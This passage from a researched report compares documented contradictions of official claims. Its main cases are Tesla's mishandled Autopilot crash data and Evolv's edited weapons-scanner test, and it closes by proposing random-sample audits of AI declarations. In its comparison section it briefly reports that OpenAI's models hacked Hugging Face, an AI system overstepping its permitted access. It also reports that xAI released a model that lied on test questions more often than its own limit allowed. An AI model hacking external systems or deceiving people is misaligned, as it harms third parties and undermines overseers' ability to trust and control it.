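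The cruise control had limited the car to 45 miles per hour on this road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 while the car continued to steer itself. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

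McGee told the police he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later accepted that stopping was his job, but he had believed the car would not hit a parked vehicle.

Tesla's own records showed that the driver was habitually inattentive. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", which shut off Autopilot after repeated warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. The owner's manual stated that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane country roads like the one where he crashed.

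### Whether Tesla withheld the crash data

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally gathers the relevant data into a package called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to the company. Tesla's system indexes the package, unpacks it and distributes the files across its servers. Staff can then use the files to make an "augmented video" of what the car detected and what it was trying to do.

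*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what happened when the plaintiffs asked for this material.

| Date | Event | Tesla's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs begin asking for crash data and an augmented video | It would search for video clips and data |
| May 2024 | The parties return to court over missing data | It had no car log data beyond what it had produced |
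| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtain the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol | It had not had access to them |
| October 2024 | Both sides inspect the computers | It produced more log data, but no snapshot |
| After the inspection | The plaintiffs' experts recover the whole snapshot and find that the car had sent it to Tesla | It had the snapshot on its servers after all |

A hacker known online as greentheonly, who had experience recovering data from damaged Teslas, was one of the people who examined the data. According to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025), he met the plaintiffs' lawyers in a Starbucks near Miami airport and plugged in a flash drive holding a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents, an exact duplicate that can be examined without altering the original. Within minutes he found the key data, marked for deletion, and confirmation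 that Tesla had received it. Computers often don't erase a file as soon as it is marked for deletion, so an expert may be able to recover the contents until something else overwrites them.

Tesla told the court that it had made an honest mistake. It said it had searched its servers by the ID numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It also said it had no reason to try the "unconventional and untested" recovery methods that the plaintiffs' expert used.

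The plaintiffs alleged a cover-up. They said somebody at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from its servers, and that the company had talked a police investigator out of requesting the data and tried to overwrite the copy in the car once the plaintiffs had access to it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective.

In April 2025 Bloom refused both requests. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, and the plaintiffs now had the data three months before trial. She found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce it, and ordered Tesla to pay the resulting costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees. The plaintiffs had asked for some of the harshest penalties available, which require strong proof of bad faith, so her ruling does not prove that every suspicion about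 Tesla was unfounded. But her finding of negligence is the only judicial finding on Tesla's motives in this case.

At the trial, Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports his argument that Tesla had no motive to hide the data because it showed the driver was mainly at fault. This argument has some force, but people who hide a record do not always know how a jury will interpret it.

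Whatever the motive, the recovered data contradicted Tesla's claim that it had never received the snapshot from this car's crash, and Tesla conceded that the claim was wrong. The plaintiffs had been unable to disprove it for well over a year. If the police had discarded the car's computer, Tesla's mistaken account of its own records would probably have gone uncorrected.

A state judge took a harsher view of Tesla's conduct in a separate Florida lawsuit. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of requested reports and other testing documents in July 2025, nearly two years after the first of two court orders to produce evidence. In October the judge found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of those orders. The finding makes Tesla's record on producing evidence look worse, though it doesn't show that Tesla acted deliberately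 in *Benavides*.

### What the car had detected

By June 2025 neither side disputed that the car had detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe while McGee was reaching for his phone. It did not sound an alarm or apply the emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot displayed a visual alert and switched itself off, with no stated cause.

The plaintiffs also said that log data Tesla had produced late would prove that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. A car traveling at 62 miles per hour covers 350 feet in just under four seconds, and it can stop within that distance on a dry road if it brakes hard immediately.

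A car can detect an object without having software designed to respond to it. Tesla argued that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could not brake or steer. It said that emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, not to the side of one parked beyond the end of the road. A car that braked for everything near its path might stop for no reason and cause a crash behind it. Even Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, had not firmly concluded before trial that the emergency brakes should have triggered.

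The data helped both sides because it showed that the car had detected the danger but had not warned McGee, and that McGee had been pressing the accelerator.

### The verdict and the appeal

Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claims that Tesla had built this car incorrectly and that it had negligently misrepresented Autopilot. The jury considered whether the design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The plaintiffs criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, checking their attention through the steering wheel rather than with a camera, and designing emergency braking that did not respond to hazards outside the lane.

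Tesla replied that its car matched or exceeded the industry's standards. It said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only the Cadillac CT6, whose system was hands-free, restricted it to approved roads, and only four cars used cameras to watch the driver. Tesla also argued that no car on the market could have prevented this crash.

This argument is stronger about braking than about where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. Cadillac's system was different, but it showed that a carmaker could restrict driver assistance by location. Bloom cited Tesla's refusal to restrict Autopilot this way, despite the NTSB's warning, when she allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages. It is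 less clear that a restriction would have saved Benavides Leon, since McGee might have dropped his phone and looked down in any car.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the harm to Angulo at $70 million and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of these damages at $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the estate. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

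Bloom ruled during the trial that Tesla's handling of the crash data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla considers her decision to allow that argument grounds for a new trial. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, came close to saying in the press that the $200 million punitive award was a punishment for hiding data. Two outside experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) explained the award by pointing to the design, the weak driver monitoring and Tesla's marketing rather than the data, though one of them, Koopman, said he had not yet seen the trial transcripts.

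In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the award. Florida reserves them for conduct that shows a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. In February 2025 a state appeals court refused to let another plaintiff seek punitive damages from Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash, partly because it considered the technology state of the art. Tesla argues that this decision rules out punitive damages in this case too.

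Even if the courts uphold punitive damages against Tesla, they may reduce the amount. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the cap applies to its own share of the compensatory damages, about $43 million, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million. If the cap applied to the full $129 million that the jury assessed, the limit would be $387 million, well above the award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to the $43 million it owes in compensation.

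The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other industry groups support Tesla's appeal. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features. In a separate brief, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Both briefs date from July 2026. The Chamber's case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

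### What Tesla told California and what it told the public

Bloom dismissed the misrepresentation claim because Florida law requires people who sue over a negligent misrepresentation to have relied on it themselves, and Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. The dismissal was not based on a finding that Tesla's marketing was accurate.

In a video released before McGee bought his car, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one car crashed during filming. NHTSA later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggested that drivers were not in control. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself.

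The plaintiffs sometimes overstated this part of their case. Hanson Bridgett notes that the court criticised them for taking statements out of context. Bloom's summary of one interview is also stronger than the words she quotes. She says Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed two days before the crash that Autopilot did not require driver monitoring, but in the quoted passage he predicts that Tesla will need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months.

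Tesla described its technology much more cautiously to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In letters from late 2020, a Tesla lawyer told the department that neither Autopilot nor the more advanced package sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability" made its cars autonomous. Both were Level 2 driver-assistance systems. PlainSite, a website that publishes legal records, obtained the letters through a public-records request and released them in March 2021. The classification mattered to Tesla because companies that test autonomous cars in California need a DMV permit and must file reports on their tests.

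In January 2021, after the letters were written but before they were released, Musk told investors he was highly confident that a Tesla would be able to drive itself more reliably than a human that year. This doesn't strictly contradict the letters, which described the present rather than the future. But according to the DMV's notes of a call that March, also released under public-records law, Tesla's head of Autopilot software said that a public claim by Musk did not match engineering reality. The product's name is harder to defend than the forecast, because customers who bought "Full Self-Driving Capability" received a system that, as Tesla assured the regulator, did not make the car self-driving.

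The DMV brought a case against Tesla in 2022 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and the advertising for them. Tesla argued that it had plainly told drivers to stay attentive. In December 2025, after a hearing before an administrative judge, the department found the marketing deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing first. In February 2026 the department accepted that Tesla had done so by dropping the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and it imposed no suspension. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". The company sued to overturn the finding of deception.

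A regulator can act against advertising that is likely to mislead, but private plaintiffs may have to show who saw it. Tesla is using that point against car buyers who brought a class action over its "self-driving" claims. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that there is no proof all of the buyers saw the disputed statement on its website.

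## Evolv's weapons scanners and the edited test report

In March 2022, Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company that makes weapons scanners, announced that its main product had scored 2.84 out of 3 in an outside test. The university that ran the test later released a longer version of the test report by mistake, along with emails about it. These documents showed that the scanner had done badly on knives and that an Evolv employee had struck this finding from a draft.

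### What Evolv sold and what it claimed

People walk through the Evolv Express scanner without stopping or emptying their pockets. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. Evolv says AI then tells weapons from phones and keys. The company's customers include stadiums, hospitals and, according to the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law), more than 800 schools in 40 states.

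Evolv promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its website. Peter George, then its chief executive, said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". Evolv also claimed that its scanner could cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors.

These promises are in tension. Customers choose a sensitivity setting, and a higher setting catches more weapons but causes more false alarms, which staff must check by hand. A claim about detection therefore means little without the sensitivity setting and the false alarm rate at that setting.

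Buyers had few ways to check Evolv's claims. IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, usually buys the products it tests on the open market. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology*, a speaker from IPVM says that only Evolv sold the scanners and that it would not let IPVM test them. A published test by an outside organization was therefore valuable to Evolv's sales staff.

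### The test in Columbus

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the test in October 2021 at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evaluators from sports and event venues scored the scanner from 0 to 3 on a long list of criteria.

Evolv paid for the NCS4 report. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* cites a draft agreement that names Evolv as "sponsor", and emails about a late payment. Two people familiar with the costs put the fee at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. The published report did not mention the payment or the sponsorships.

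Evolv's influence over the test criteria is more worrying than the fee, which does not prove that the test was biased. NCS4 sent Evolv a template in July 2021. Evolv returned a first draft of the criteria three weeks later and was still revising them the day before the test. When NCS4 found the list "a bit on the short side", its director of training suggested adding features that Evolv liked to show in sales demonstrations.

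Evolv partly disclosed its role in writing the criteria. Its press release stated that they were "developed in cooperation with the NCS4", but few readers would have guessed from this that the company had written the first draft.

For the knife criterion, the evaluators judged only whether the scanner was "capable of detecting" steel and other iron-based knives longer than five inches, with no minimum detection rate. They still gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3.

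| Subject | Drafts or full report | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Very small pistols | 92 per cent detected | No separate result |
| Large knives | 42 per cent missed in 24 walkthroughs; score of 1.3 | No separate result |
| Bomb materials | An evaluator noted that the scanner could not detect metals without iron | Comment removed |
| Umbrellas and similar objects | "Will" cause false alerts (not tested) | "May" cause false alerts (not tested) |
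| Advice to Evolv | Be fully transparent with potential customers | Removed |

The figures for knives come from BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. IPVM reports an overall detection rate of 53 per cent, while the BBC's figures imply 58 per cent, and neither explains the difference. With so few walkthroughs, the true rate for the same mix of knives could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent. The rate also depends on the mix, because the scanner missed some types of knife every time.

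It did much better on guns and detected most of them. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, its misses were two passes with very small pistols. IPVM argues that an ordinary metal detector would catch such a pistol almost every time.

The public report hid the knife result in an average. It gave a single score of 2.7 for eight assessments of how well the scanner detected ferrous metal (metal containing iron). If knives scored 1.3, the other seven assessments must have averaged about 2.9, so a buyer who saw only the 2.7 could not have known that one had gone so badly. The knife result had even less effect on the headline score of 2.84, which gave knife detection no more weight than whether a tablet displayed a red icon when it lost its connection.

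### What Evolv removed

NCS4 sent Evolv a draft in December 2021. Richard Abraham, the Evolv vice-president managing the exercise, replied that the results "appear lower than expected". At least 14 drafts followed over the next three months.

In the draft of 19 January 2022, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected" and the score of 1.3. Five days later Evolv returned two versions, one to publish and one to keep private. The final public report had 25 pages and the private one 52.

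The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief, Dana Loof, asked NCS4 to delete a mediocre score for the scanner's audible alarm. NCS4 refused. However, Abraham had deleted a score of 2.0 in January for a tool that helps customers choose a sensitivity setting, and the public report listed that tool as unrated. NCS4 said the evaluators had not given enough feedback on it, but IPVM found ratings from all three evaluators in the original draft.

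NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report directly. It said it had used tracked changes to collect comments, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their remarks. If so, Evolv's deletions were requests, and NCS4 shares the blame for granting them. Loof told IPVM that Evolv had never asked for changes to the scores, but Evolv's deletions included at least one score.

Evolv's better defence is its argument that a detailed public report would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past the scanners. It offers the full version to security professionals responsible for using Express, under a confidentiality agreement. The BBC partly accepted the concern, and did not identify the knives that got through or give details about bombs.

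This security argument justifies withholding the details, but not the general finding that the scanner often missed large knives. Head teachers needed to know that, and publishing it would not have shown attackers which knife to bring. Security also doesn't explain why Evolv wanted to remove a poor score for the alarm's sound.

### Whether the documents contradict the claims

On the day it was published, Abraham wrote on Evolv's website that the report provided "third party validation" from "a trusted, fully independent third party". Documents about the same test contradict that claim. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions, and NCS4 explained the edits rather than denying them.

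The test was not "fully independent", because Evolv paid for it, helped write the criteria and removed findings it disliked. NCS4 was a separate institution and the evaluators did not work for Evolv, which would support a claim that outsiders had observed the test. NCS4 told IPVM that reports of this kind are not "a validation of capabilities".

The test also contradicts Evolv's claims to detect all weapons and all large tactical knives. George made the knife claim in 2021, possibly before he could have known the results, but Evolv still promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its website in October 2022, a year after the test.

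Evolv overstated at least one other test. It told the BBC that a British government security body had tested its system, which the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv later changed its claims about British testing to "better reflect the process taken".

Unlike Microsoft's first reviewers, the people who tested Express found the problem and recommended telling customers, but their warning was missing from the published report. A separate tester is therefore not enough if the company being tested can decide which findings the public sees, which matters for who should choose and pay auditors.

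IPVM obtained the longer version only because the university released it by mistake in response to a public-records request. The university later refused to give NBC Chicago a copy. The American Civil Liberties Union defended IPVM against legal threats over its reporting.

### The stabbing in Utica

The school district in Utica, New York, bought a $3.7 million Evolv scanner system for 13 schools in March 2022, the month NCS4 published its report. On 31 October, a student at Proctor High School stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo, wounding him in the head, neck, back and hand.

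A source at the school who described the security footage to the BBC said the attacker had walked through the scanners. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* gives the knife's length as more than nine inches, while the FTC gives it as seven. Either length makes it a large knife, the kind on which the scanner had scored 1.3.

Brian Nolan, the district's superintendent, said an investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". That overstates the limitation, since the scanner detected more than half of the knives in Columbus and Evolv had listed knives among the weapons it could find. But his remark suggests that nobody had given him the results. When the BBC asked Evolv whether it had told schools about them, the company did not answer but referred the BBC to a blog post in which George wrote that Evolv told its customers' security professionals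 about the system's limitations.

Utica replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but kept the scanners in its other 12 schools because it could not afford to replace them. Staff at those schools later found three more knives on students, each time because somebody had reported the knife, not because a scanner had detected it.

According to the FTC, school officials also raised the scanner's sensitivity after the stabbing, which produced a 50 per cent false alarm rate. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives. It warned that the scanner would still miss some knives and that schools might need more staff, and it suggested conveyor belts so that harmless items could bypass the scanner. A school that followed this advice would lose much of the convenience that had made Express attractive.

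### The federal case and its limits

The FTC had been investigating Evolv since October 2023, StateScoop reports. On 26 November 2024, it filed a complaint and a settlement together after a 5–0 vote by its commissioners.

In the first of two counts, the FTC alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that settings high enough to detect them better could raise false alarms to 50 per cent. The second count concerned the NCS4 report. According to Commissioner Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv had failed to disclose that it helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored NCS4's luncheons. His summary does not mention the fee for the test, and IPVM's documents remain the main evidence of it.

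These are allegations, not findings, and Evolv neither admits nor denies them in the order reproduced with the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). A federal magistrate judge signed the order on 5 December.

The order permanently bars Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs or testing. When the company makes claims on these subjects, it must already have evidence from work that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods accepted in their profession. It must also keep records of its advertisements and customer complaints, and give the FTC documents on request.

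Schools got less. Those that had signed contracts between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 could cancel within 60 days and owe nothing further, but Evolv did not have to refund what they had already paid. The order excludes schools and districts that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or added units more than 45 days after they began using the scanners. Presumably the FTC thought these customers knew what they were buying. Utica also seems to have been ineligible, because it bought its system in March 2022, just before the period began.

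The FTC had little legal authority to demand more. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not recover money for customers under the part of the law this case relied on. Ferguson thought the right to cancel was already "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that it exceeded that authority because it rewrote contracts and relieved schools of payments they owed.

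The order does not require Evolv to publish the full NCS4 report or to name the sponsor whenever it advertises a test. If Evolv again called a test independent after paying for it and editing the results, the FTC could argue the claim was misleading. The order binds Evolv but not NCS4, which had published the shortened report under its own name.

Evolv (2024) said it disagreed with the allegations, welcomed not having to pay anything, and said that the FTC had not disputed the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". It told NBC Chicago that the inquiry was about "historical marketing materials". The FTC did accuse Evolv of deceptive marketing, not of selling a defective product. But the complaint alleged that the scanner does not reliably detect guns and knives, which seems to challenge its effectiveness.

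### Evolv since the settlement

Shareholders have done better than schools. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reported a proposed settlement of claims that Evolv had misled investors about its product, testing, contracts and accounts. Because the accounting claims were also serious, the sum does not measure the harm from the edited report. Evolv had made some sales with "extra-contractual terms and conditions" that affected the revenue it reported.

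KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that a district near Salt Lake City called the scanners an "effective deterrent" and said students had brought fewer weapons to school since it installed them. The scanners might well deter students who do not know which weapons go undetected, though the district did not rule out other causes. The district was paying $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the machines, so labour would cost more than three times as much as the equipment.

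Evolv is still growing. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, including some in education, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Evolv's *Press Contacts* page lists third-quarter revenue of $47.3 million, up 10 per cent from a year earlier, and a net loss of $15.6 million.

NCS4 now describes its tests more candidly. On its *Operational Exercise* page, it calls them a service to "solution providers", the companies that sell the products, and explains that those companies help define the criteria and review the draft. But it now makes the reports available only to members of its online network.

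## What the cases share and where they differ

Documents clearly contradict claims by xAI, Tesla and Evolv, three of the seven organisations. The evidence against OpenAI, Microsoft and the two welfare agencies is weaker, although none of the four published enough to support all its claims.

| Organisation | Claim | Who judged it | Document | How it came out | Delay | Official consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
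| OpenAI | It followed its safety framework | Its own safety committee and leaders | System card | OpenAI published it | Allegation within five days | None public |
| xAI | It would release only models that lied on under half the questions in a test | xAI | Model card | xAI published it | Six days | None; the rule was voluntary |
| British department (DWP) | Its fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns" | Its own analysts | The analysis, then fuller figures | Freedom-of-information request, then publication | A year to the fuller figures | None; a watchdog closed its inquiry |
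| Swedish agency | Its model was lawful | The agency | Data on 6,129 investigations | Freedom-of-information request to its inspectorate | Three years from first request to article | Regulator closed the case without a ruling |
| Microsoft | It found no evidence of harm or of a breach of its terms | Microsoft and an unnamed firm | Internal records | Leak and interviews | Twelve weeks | None public |
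| Tesla | It had never received the crash data | Tesla | The data itself | Experts recovered it during a lawsuit | Well over a year | Court order to pay costs |
| Evolv | A "fully independent" test validated its scanner | A test centre that Evolv paid | Full test report and emails | A university released them by mistake | About eight months | FTC order with no fine; some schools could cancel |

The table leaves out the $243 million verdict against Tesla because the jury judged the car's design and Tesla's warnings, not what Tesla had told the victims' lawyers. Only Tesla and Evolv faced an official order over the claims listed here. Tesla's came from a court managing a lawsuit and Evolv's from a consumer protection agency, and neither order relied on a law about AI.

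### Four types of failure

Of the four tests for a contradiction, authenticity was the easiest to settle, because none of the seven organisations appears to have called a document a forgery. The cases fall into four types according to the other three tests: a specific claim, a matching version and no reasonable way to reconcile the claim with the document.

xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 was a plain conflict with a stated rule. The limit and the score were both numbers, and xAI published both. Tesla's claim fails just as plainly, but it fits this type less neatly because the recovered data contradicted a statement of fact about Tesla's own servers, not a rule.

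OpenAI's case is a disputed reading because its interpretation of the framework is weaker than the Midas Project's but not unreasonable. Another dispute over the framework arose in July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the internal model involved looked "awfully like" it had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must have certain safeguards before continuing development. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also thought a plain reading of the framework supported that conclusion. Similar disputes can arise with each new model as long as OpenAI both writes the framework and interprets it.

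Microsoft could not know whether its claim was true, because it would not look at what the Israeli military stored on its servers. It had more control over emergency requests. Microsoft (2025) stated that it approved some and refused others when Israel asked for help after the attack of 7 October 2023. But it did not make case-by-case decisions about the defence ministry's everyday use of its cloud, which included the surveillance archive. Two other claims have the same weakness. OpenAI relied on its model lacking long-range autonomy without having a robust test for it, and DWP reported no immediate concerns about race or sex without having tested for either.

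Evolv and DWP both published selectively. The public report of Evolv's test gave a good average and left out the poor result for knives, and DWP gave Parliament its conclusion without the figures. According to Computer Weekly, DWP planned in February 2024 to repeat its fairness analysis every quarter, but it appears to have published only one full assessment since then, from July 2025.

The Swedish agency also belongs here, though it published almost nothing. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* cites a partly redacted 2020 note in which the agency's data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal. The agency knew of this doubt when it told the press four years later that the system fully complied with Swedish law, though the doubt doesn't prove that the system was unlawful.

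Gallagher sorts developers' failures into ignoring the rules, evading them and changing them. The first roughly corresponds to a plain conflict and the second to a disputed reading. Changing the rules has no counterpart among the four types, because a developer that weakens its promise before breaking it makes no false declaration. Gallagher gives the example of Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. That change may be worse for safety than xAI's breach, even though it involved no false declaration.

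Gallagher also describes a case in which Google may have cited tests of the wrong version of its model. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had run further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated mode had already been running on the newer model.

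### Whether anyone meant to deceive

No court or regulator has found that any of the seven organisations meant to deceive people with its claim in the table. The judge in Tesla's case found negligence and was not persuaded of anything worse. The FTC accused Evolv of deception, but under American consumer law a claim can be deceptive because it is likely to mislead, whatever the company intended.

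The Evolv case comes closest to showing intent, because the company advertised the test as independent after an employee had deleted the finding on knives. Its security argument also doesn't explain every deletion. Devin Kim alleges that an xAI co-founder misdescribed a model to avoid testing, which would be stronger evidence of intent if he could prove it.

An honest assessor can also give a false assurance. Autischer and colleagues used documentation to rebuild a system that sorted faces into four emotions. Their version was right about 54 per cent of the time, but its average confidence in its answers was only 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent that would mean it had no preference among the four. The accuracy figure was correct, but an assessor who certified the system on that figure alone would have missed the low confidence.

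A summary can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. In their abstract, Autischer and colleagues describe "comprehensive fairness across demographic groups" in their improved system. Later, they report that the system was right for only 46 per cent of faces aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68 per cent for younger people. They explain that they could not find more training data for older people, who were not the main audience for the art installation that used the system. That is a fair reason, and they gave the figure, but someone who read only the abstract would be in much the same position as the MPs who read DWP's annual report.

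Commercial pressure can bias honest people too. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, as saying that the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, staff deciding whether an uncertain test result should delay a product may lean towards release.

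Intent matters when a court decides on a punishment, but it makes little difference to a school that bought scanners which miss knives or to an honest parent under investigation.

### Which claims outsiders can check

OpenAI and xAI had each published a promise and a result specific enough for critics to compare using only public information.

Freedom-of-information laws applied to Evolv's test only because a public university ran it. A private laboratory could have withheld the full report. Even public bodies can resist disclosure for years. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* says its reporters sent requests in nine countries. In the Netherlands and France they obtained code and models they could run themselves, but they found the Swedish agency "by a large margin" the least transparent and went to court twice over its records. In Britain, Big Brother Watch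 reports that DWP went to court to try to keep details of its model's data risks secret.

The Tesla data came out because a woman died, her family and the injured survivor sued, and the police had kept the car's computer. Most harm from software leaves no physical evidence, and many of those affected never learn that software was involved. An Amnesty International researcher told Lighthouse that most people the Swedish model flagged did not know about it, which makes the decision hard to challenge.

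The Microsoft story depended on insiders who leaked documents and described what the military was storing. Such people risk their jobs, and the public cannot know how many others stayed silent.

Outsiders therefore have little way to check the declaration of a private company that publishes little, sells to other private companies and causes harm in small amounts. A developer of software that ranks job applicants could easily fit that description. Unless an employee leaks documents or a rejected applicant sues, outsiders may never see anything that could contradict the company's declaration.

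### Why seven cases cannot give a rate

All seven cases are known because documents surfaced, so they cannot show how often self-certification is false. Only the false declarations that become public can be counted, and their number depends on how many organisations make declarations, what share of those declarations are false, and what share of the false ones come to light.

The seven cases do not show how common false declarations are. Suppose organisations make 10,000 declarations. The public would hear of seven false ones if 1 per cent were false and 7 per cent of those came to light, or if half were false and 0.14 per cent of those came to light. These figures are invented, but the seven cases rule out neither possibility.

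The cases also can't show which kinds of organisation fail most often. xAI was caught because it had set a specific number, and a rival without one could not have failed in that way. Twenty companies have promised since 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but only twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models. The other eight therefore had no published framework that they could be accused of breaking.

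Even for the twelve, a count of complaints would mislead. Gallagher criticises four of them, but each company releases many models and makes many claims about them, so this doesn't mean a third of developers' declarations are false. The missing cases also include successes, since a model card that matches its developer's framework rarely makes the news. We can infer little from the mix of types either, because plain conflicts are the easiest to spot, while a claim made without the means to know whether it is true may never attract attention.

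Welfare agencies already deal with this problem by checking random samples. To estimate how often parents made mistakes, the Swedish agency had caseworkers check a random sample of applications, and they found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 per cent of them. The agency could not have estimated that rate from the applications its model had flagged, because the model picked them for looking suspicious. Similarly, DWP can say that its model finds fraud about three times as well as chance only because it also sends caseworkers some randomly chosen requests.

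An inspector could treat declarations about AI in the same way. The inspector would need a complete list of them, including those from companies that nobody has complained about, and would draw a random sample from it. The inspector would then check each sampled declaration against the system and its records, and publish how many were accurate and how many were false. If 8 out of 100 were false, the rate among all declarations would probably be between about 4 and 15 per cent. If none were, it would probably be below 3 per cent.

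Those ranges assume the inspector catches every false declaration. An inspector who only read the paperwork would have passed the emotion-recognition system, and one who caught half the false declarations would report about half the true rate. The inspector would also need a fixed rule for disputed readings, since the result depends on whether OpenAI's case is counted as false.

No AI study appears to have done this. Autischer and colleagues certified a single system. The Midas Project tracks changes to the major developers' safety policies and violations of them, but it depends on what becomes public. Researchers have checked whether many employers posted the audits required by New York City's hiring law, but not whether those audits were right.

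### Whether disclosure worked

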